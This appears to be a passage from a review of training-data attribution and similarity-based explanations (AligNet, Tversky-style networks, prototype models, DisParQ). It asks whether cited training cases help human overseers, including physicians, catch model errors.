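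The extra training step measures what would change the model now, which may not be what taught it the fact. If the model learned a fact thoroughly early on, training again on the passages that taught it may have no effect, as with text A in the worked example. TrackStar found more passages that stated the facts for larger models trained for longer, so the difference may be smaller in today's models.

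In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by retraining small models. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the second model could still answer many of the questions from less direct evidence.

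The researchers then examined the facts that only the first model had learned, since the removed sentences must have mattered for those. Among the ten texts with the highest estimated influence, 66% mentioned only one half of the fact and 19% mentioned both. The single mentions may have helped, or the method may have ranked them too high. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers removed many single mentions along with the sentences that stated the facts.

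The choice of method also determines which texts a user sees. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 ways of ranking training texts on 35 fine-tuned language models. Rankings based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with rankings based on text embeddings. Word overlap often picked up instructions that many training examples repeated. Some other methods grouped texts by how the model should behave, for example placing refusals of unsafe requests near answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. A person would see no common topic in these texts, although both kinds teach the model to say what it can't provide.

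### What people do with the texts

There is little direct evidence on whether any of these texts help people catch a language model's errors. The most relevant experiment is in Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In it, 46 physicians in dermatology used CORA, a system that retrieves guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

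The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. The next table covers the decisions where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to the correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
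| CORA wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources was worthwhile, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians rating them saw support in the sources, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians who had started with a correct answer usually switched to the wrong one. This finding rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which answers seemed to have support. A physician who already found a wrong answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study can't show how much of the gain or harm came from the sources. It also doesn't separate case reports from guidelines and textbooks, which support an answer by stating a rule rather than describing a similar case.

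Evidence from law is less direct. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which advanced law students used a retrieval tool and a reasoning model for tasks such as drafting letters and complaints. Their productivity gains ranged from about 30% to more than 100%, but people can work faster without catching more errors. The closest evidence on training texts ranked by influence is the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues with dog photographs, in which ranked training images did not help people tell a defective classifier from a sound one. Texts may be even harder to use this way, because a reader can take in a row of photographs at a glance but has to read every passage to find what it shares with the answer.

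## Can a model's similarity be brought closer to people's without making its explanations misleading?

Developers can try to close the similarity gap by training a model on human judgments, giving it a different formula for similarity, or changing which cases they show the overseer. Any of these can make a cited case easier to recognise, but none guarantees that the resemblance a person sees is the reason for the model's answer. If the answer is wrong, a more convincing example would leave the overseer worse off.

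### AligNet: training on simulated judgments

The obvious approach is to train a vision model directly on human similarity judgments, but this can make the model worse at other tasks. The THINGS collection has 4.7 million judgments, but they cover only 1,854 pictures. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that powerful models overfit to so few pictures and lose many of their earlier skills. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two models this way, almost every version became worse than the original at recognising ImageNet objects from a single example.

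They developed AligNet to get around the shortage of pictures. It has three steps:

1. **Teacher.** The researchers take SigLIP-So400m, a large image-text model, and leave its parameters alone. They learn a linear transformation of its embeddings, x′ = Wx + b, that brings its choices on THINGS triplets closer to people's. The targets are probabilities, so the teacher also learns which triplets people disagree about. A penalty keeps W close to a uniform stretch, which would leave every nearest neighbour unchanged. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, with a noise ceiling of about 67%.
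2. **Synthetic triplets.** Software uses the teacher's embeddings to sort ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures into clusters. It then draws two pictures from one cluster and one from another, ten million times. For each triplet, the teacher estimates how likely people are to find each pair the most similar.
3. **Distillation.** Another model, the student, trains until its own probabilities match the teacher's. A second penalty keeps its parameters near their starting values.

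The lizard triplet shows what distillation does. The model in that example gave a probability of 39% to lizard and plant as the closest pair, 32% to lizard and dog, and 29% to plant and dog. Suppose the teacher gives 20%, 70% and 10%. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the three pairs:

0.2 × log(0.2/0.39) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.32) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.29) ≈ 0.31

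The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so training moves the lizard towards the dog and away from the plant.

The next table shows scores on the Levels triplets, averaged over seven students. The middle row comes from a control in which the students copied the teacher *before* it had learned from human judgments.

| | Broad | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 44.5% | 51.6% | 86.7% |
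| After copying the unmodified teacher | 54.7% | 57.6% | 91.4% |
| After AligNet | 67.5% | 60.7% | 93.8% |

On broad triplets, every student reached 65.7% to 68.6%, regardless of its starting score. The gain on fine triplets was smaller, and about two thirds of it appeared when students copied a better model without any human judgments. DINOv1 stayed at 62.9% on fine triplets. The small gain matters because fine triplets are closer to what an overseer sees. Still, a developer using ViT-L would benefit a lot, since its score on fine triplets rose from 40.8% to 59.5%.

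The improvement was also limited on ratings from earlier studies. Within single categories, AligNet brought models closer to people on animals and cars but made no clear difference on fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that THINGS contains too few of these. THINGS is a collection of everyday objects, so there is little reason to expect a model trained this way to compare two X-rays as a radiologist would.

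On broad triplets, AligNet also raised the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times from less than 0.2 to about 0.5. A similarity score shown beside a cited case might therefore better indicate how obvious the resemblance will seem to people.

The students became better at most other tasks too. A simple classifier that learned each class from one labelled picture became more accurate in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The control students gained nearly as much, so most of this benefit came from the teacher and the distillation. Human judgments added only a small but consistent amount. Accuracy on photographs that models tend to misclassify rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. It rose less on corrupted pictures (1.8 points) and on drawings and sculptures (1.4 points), where SigLIP got slightly worse.

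### Tversky's formula inside a network

Most networks compare embeddings by distance, angle or dot product. Doumbouya and colleagues replaced these with Tversky's contrast model, which adds up shared features and subtracts unshared ones. Tversky's features are either present or absent, but training needs quantities that change gradually, so the researchers represented each feature as a learned list of numbers. The dot product of an input with that list measures how much of the feature the input has, and a product of zero or less means the feature is absent.

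For example, let the features be a hazy patch, (1, 0), and a pacemaker, (0, 1). A new X-ray at (3, −1) has 3 units of haze and no pacemaker, and a stored prototype at (2, 2) has 2 units of each. One version of the method multiplies the amounts of a shared feature, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. The only unshared feature is the prototype's pacemaker, at 2 units. With θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the new X-ray's similarity to the prototype is 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 5.6, and the prototype's similarity to the new X-ray is 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 4.8. An ordinary dot product gives 4 in both directions.

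The researchers put this calculation in the last layer of an image classifier and trained it to classify bird species. When they trained only that layer, accuracy was 44.9%, compared with 36.0% for an ordinary layer. When they trained the whole network from its usual starting point, the two layers were nearly equal in accuracy (83.7% and 83.6%). The new layer also had more parameters, which may explain part of the first gain. In language models trained from scratch, by contrast, the method improved predictions with about a third fewer parameters.

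In the trained networks, α was greater than β, as Tversky had supposed for people. On handwritten digits, the learned prototypes looked like pen strokes, whereas those of an ordinary network looked like meaningless texture. That description is the researchers' own impression, and the main experiments had no participants. Using Tversky's formula also doesn't give a network the features people use. Tversky took his features from lists that people had written, while the network learns whatever features help it predict labels. If a hospital tag helps, the network can count it as a feature two X-rays share.

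### Making prototypes easier to read

To show several patches for each prototype, ProtoConcepts changes the prototype from a point into a ball that contains several training patches (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *This Looks Like Those*). A patch anywhere inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so the software can show any of them without misrepresenting the comparison. If they all show a spotted belly in different light and against different backgrounds, the score probably depends on the belly. ProtoConcepts was about as accurate on birds as ordinary ProtoPNets.

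In the user study, online workers saw a picture and the explanations for the model's two most likely classes, then guessed which class the model had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time when each prototype had several patches, but no better than chance (51.5%) when it had one. The study used only ten pictures and did not test whether people could tell if the model's prediction was right.

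Showing more patches doesn't help if the prototype itself mixes two things, such as heads and wings. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lets the user split such a prototype by labelling some of its patches "A" and others "B". The software copies the prototype and trains one copy to respond to each group, with the rest of the network frozen. It then relearns how much each copy should count towards each class. The edit therefore changes both how the model decides and what it displays.

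Fifty-four people tried this, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. They spent six to ten minutes working on the ten prototypes that software had picked as the most mixed.

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes that users called inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Split prototypes rated more consistent than before | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between users on the labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |

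The ratings may be too high, because people were judging changes they had just asked for and had no random split to compare them with. In a separate test with automatic splits, accuracy on real birds stayed at 84.3% after ten splits, but accuracy on computer-generated birds fell as the number of splits increased.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) is designed to find consistent parts from the start, without class labels or human judgments. It uses a frozen DINOv2 model and a dictionary of 1,024 visual concepts. It describes each picture with at most 16 of these concepts and assigns every location to exactly one. A separate code records how each concept looks in that picture, such as the type of a wheel. A small network reconstructs DINOv2's summary of the whole picture from the concepts and their codes alone. The classifier receives only this reconstruction, so it has no other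 information about the picture. Accuracy on ImageNet was only slightly lower than with DINOv2 itself, at 83.2% compared with 83.4%.

In a study with 120 people, participants saw examples of a concept and picked the matching region of a new picture from four options. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net (an earlier prototype model) and 53% with CFM, which draws on language. They also rated DisParQ's concepts as the most consistent. But people can recognise a concept without understanding the model's decision. DisParQ's classification accuracy fell by 12.2 points without the codes for appearance, so people can correctly match two wheels while missing that the difference between them determines the label. Pardyl and colleagues warn that even visually coherent concepts "may encode spurious correlations".

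### Letting the user say what matters

Another option is to let users choose in what way the cases should be similar. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* describes tools of this kind that Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) built for pathologists searching for similar tissue images. Pathologists could mark the important region, pick out good examples from the results, or ask for more or less of a named concept. They preferred these tools to an ordinary search and found the results more useful, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Some also used the controls to test what the software was responding to.

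With such a tool, a doctor examining the X-ray whose patch touches the heart could ask for cases with a patch in a similar position and get case F instead of the lookalike E. The doctor's choice then determines part of the ranking. This is harmless in a reference search, where the cases aren't used to support a diagnosis. If the same search accompanied a classifier's diagnosis, a doctor could keep adjusting the search until the cases supported an existing belief.

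### Persuasion without explanation

Liu and colleagues use the term "persuasion" for having a second model, trained on human similarity judgments, pick the cases shown to explain a classifier's labels. Suppose the classifier labels a pneumonia X-ray "normal" because of a tag in the corner. The second model picks the normal X-ray that looks most like the new one. The doctor sees two similar chests and takes the older X-ray as the reason for the label, although that X-ray had nothing to do with the classifier's decision.

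This can be worse than an ordinary unfaithful explanation because it removes a warning. The classifier's own nearest neighbour might have been an X-ray with the same tag but a very different chest, which could have made the doctor suspicious. The second model will find a similar-looking X-ray whenever the predicted class contains one, whatever the classifier based its prediction on.

One defence of the two-model design is that doctors need correct diagnoses more than insight into a network. An old X-ray with a confirmed diagnosis is evidence about the patient, however the software found it. This defence is reasonable if the search covers every class and the caption makes clear that the classifier did not use the cases. When the classifier's output is "normal" and the most similar-looking X-rays all show pneumonia, the disagreement gives the doctor a reason to check the diagnosis. The defence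 fails if the search covers only the predicted class, because no such disagreement can then appear.

Even the version that doesn't mislead is limited by the quality of the similarity judgments behind it, and laypeople's judgments of X-rays sometimes contradicted the diagnoses. The doctor also can't use cases chosen this way to predict how the classifier will behave on the next patient. A doctor who believes the classifier relies on the lungs won't expect it to fail when the tags change.

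### Is one shared representation enough?

Liu and colleagues respond to the objection by using their human-compatible embedding both to classify images and to choose cases. The cited case is then a true nearest neighbour in the classifier's own embedding, and people should also find it similar. They concede that it may be impossible to match both the best classifier and human similarity perfectly, and look for a good compromise.

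This removes one kind of unfaithfulness, since no outside model picks the case. But the label may still not depend on the resemblance people see, because distance uses all the numbers in an embedding, while the decision may depend on only a few of them.

Suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first two describe the lungs, and the third is 1 if the image has a hospital tag and −1 if it doesn't. The classifier outputs "pneumonia" whenever the third number is positive.

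| X-ray | Embedding | Distance from the new X-ray | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New X-ray | (6, 5, 1) | – | pneumonia |
| Cited case | (6, 6, 1) | 1.0 | pneumonia |
| New X-ray with the tag removed | (6, 5, −1) | 2.0 | normal |
| Completely different lungs, same tag | (0, 0, 1) | 7.8 | pneumonia |

The cited case is close to the new X-ray because the lungs look alike, so the nearest-neighbour search could select it and people could judge it similar, even though the lungs have no effect on the label. Neither part of Liu and colleagues' loss requires the classifier to rely on the features that people compare. Training a classifier on AligNet's embeddings doesn't require this either.

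Finding out what a label depends on requires changing the input and checking whether the label changes. Pardyl and colleagues remove one concept at a time from a picture and measure how far the score of the predicted class falls. In their examples, the four most important concepts accounted for 56% to 100% of the total fall. A display that cites a similar case could use such a test to mark for the overseer only the shared parts whose removal weakens the prediction. However, a concept that looks like "lung" could still contain something else.

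Letting the neighbours vote on the label is a more direct solution, because distance then determines the answer. But the distance itself may come from a tag, and the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues showed that people can still accept two thirds of the wrong labels even when they see the neighbours that voted.

### Whose similarity, and what gets lost?

A model trained on human judgments learns from particular people. AligNet's judgments of everyday objects came from online participants, and the X-ray model's came from laypeople. Liu and colleagues warn that such judgments may reflect the biases of the people who made them, and that judgments based on X-rays of one sex or racial group may not suit others. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that similarity may also vary between individuals and cultures, which AligNet doesn't take into account.

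Experts seem the better source of similarity judgments for medical images, though their judgments are expensive. An expert may also group two X-rays by a cause that a layperson can't see in either, so cases chosen that way would suit a radiologist but might puzzle a patient or a hospital manager. If the model is matched to a lay overseer instead, the cases will look right to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Letting users edit the model individually makes this problem worse, because a user with a mistaken idea of what matters could build that mistake into the model. On pets, two users agreed on only half of the labels, so they would have produced different models.

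Human similarity judgments can also be the wrong target because a model may use something informative that people overlook. Liu and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, a move in Go that people found hard to comprehend. A classifier might detect a disease from a faint texture that no radiologist has learned to see. Training it to treat two X-rays as alike because they look alike to people could make it worse at detecting that texture. If it keeps using the texture, the case it cites may sometimes look wrong to people even when its label is right.

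So far, AligNet has usually raised accuracy in ordinary image recognition, with little sign of a large loss. Its penalties also keep the teacher and student models close to how they were before training. However, DINOv1 became slightly worse at judging subtle distortions in small patches of an image, which may be the sort of detail that a medical model needs. These tests also can't detect the loss of a distinction that no benchmark measures. A developer could check for such a loss by measuring accuracy on the rare diseases and subtypes that doctors care about, rather than overall accuracy, before and after training.

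### What the user studies measured

The table shows what participants did in tests of each remedy, including three from earlier sections that change only the display.

| Remedy | What participants did | Tested on rejecting wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| AligNet | compared pictures | no |
| Tversky networks | no participants in the main experiments | no |
| Shared representation | labelled images without seeing the model's answer | no |
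| Several patches per prototype | guessed which of two classes the model had predicted | no |
| Prototypes split by users | rated consistency | no |
| DisParQ | rated consistency and found matching parts | no |
| Pathology search with controls | searched for similar cases | no |
| Typical examples instead of close ones | judged whether labels were correct | yes, modest improvement |
| Boxes around matching patches | judged whether labels were correct | yes, improvement on birds but not on ImageNet |
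| Examples from several classes | judged whether labels were correct | yes, large improvement, but more correct labels rejected |

Nobody has run the test that matters most for oversight on any of the remedies that change a model's similarity or its prototypes. The remedies with direct evidence leave the model's similarity unchanged and give people more to compare.

The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could give everyone the same correct and incorrect labels, show some people neighbours from the original embedding and others neighbours from an AligNet version, and count how many labels of each kind people accept. The result is hard to predict. Better matches might make wrong labels easier to spot for everyday objects, but close neighbours already made people worse at catching errors on dog breeds, and a more human-like search might find even more convincing dogs of the wrong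 breed.
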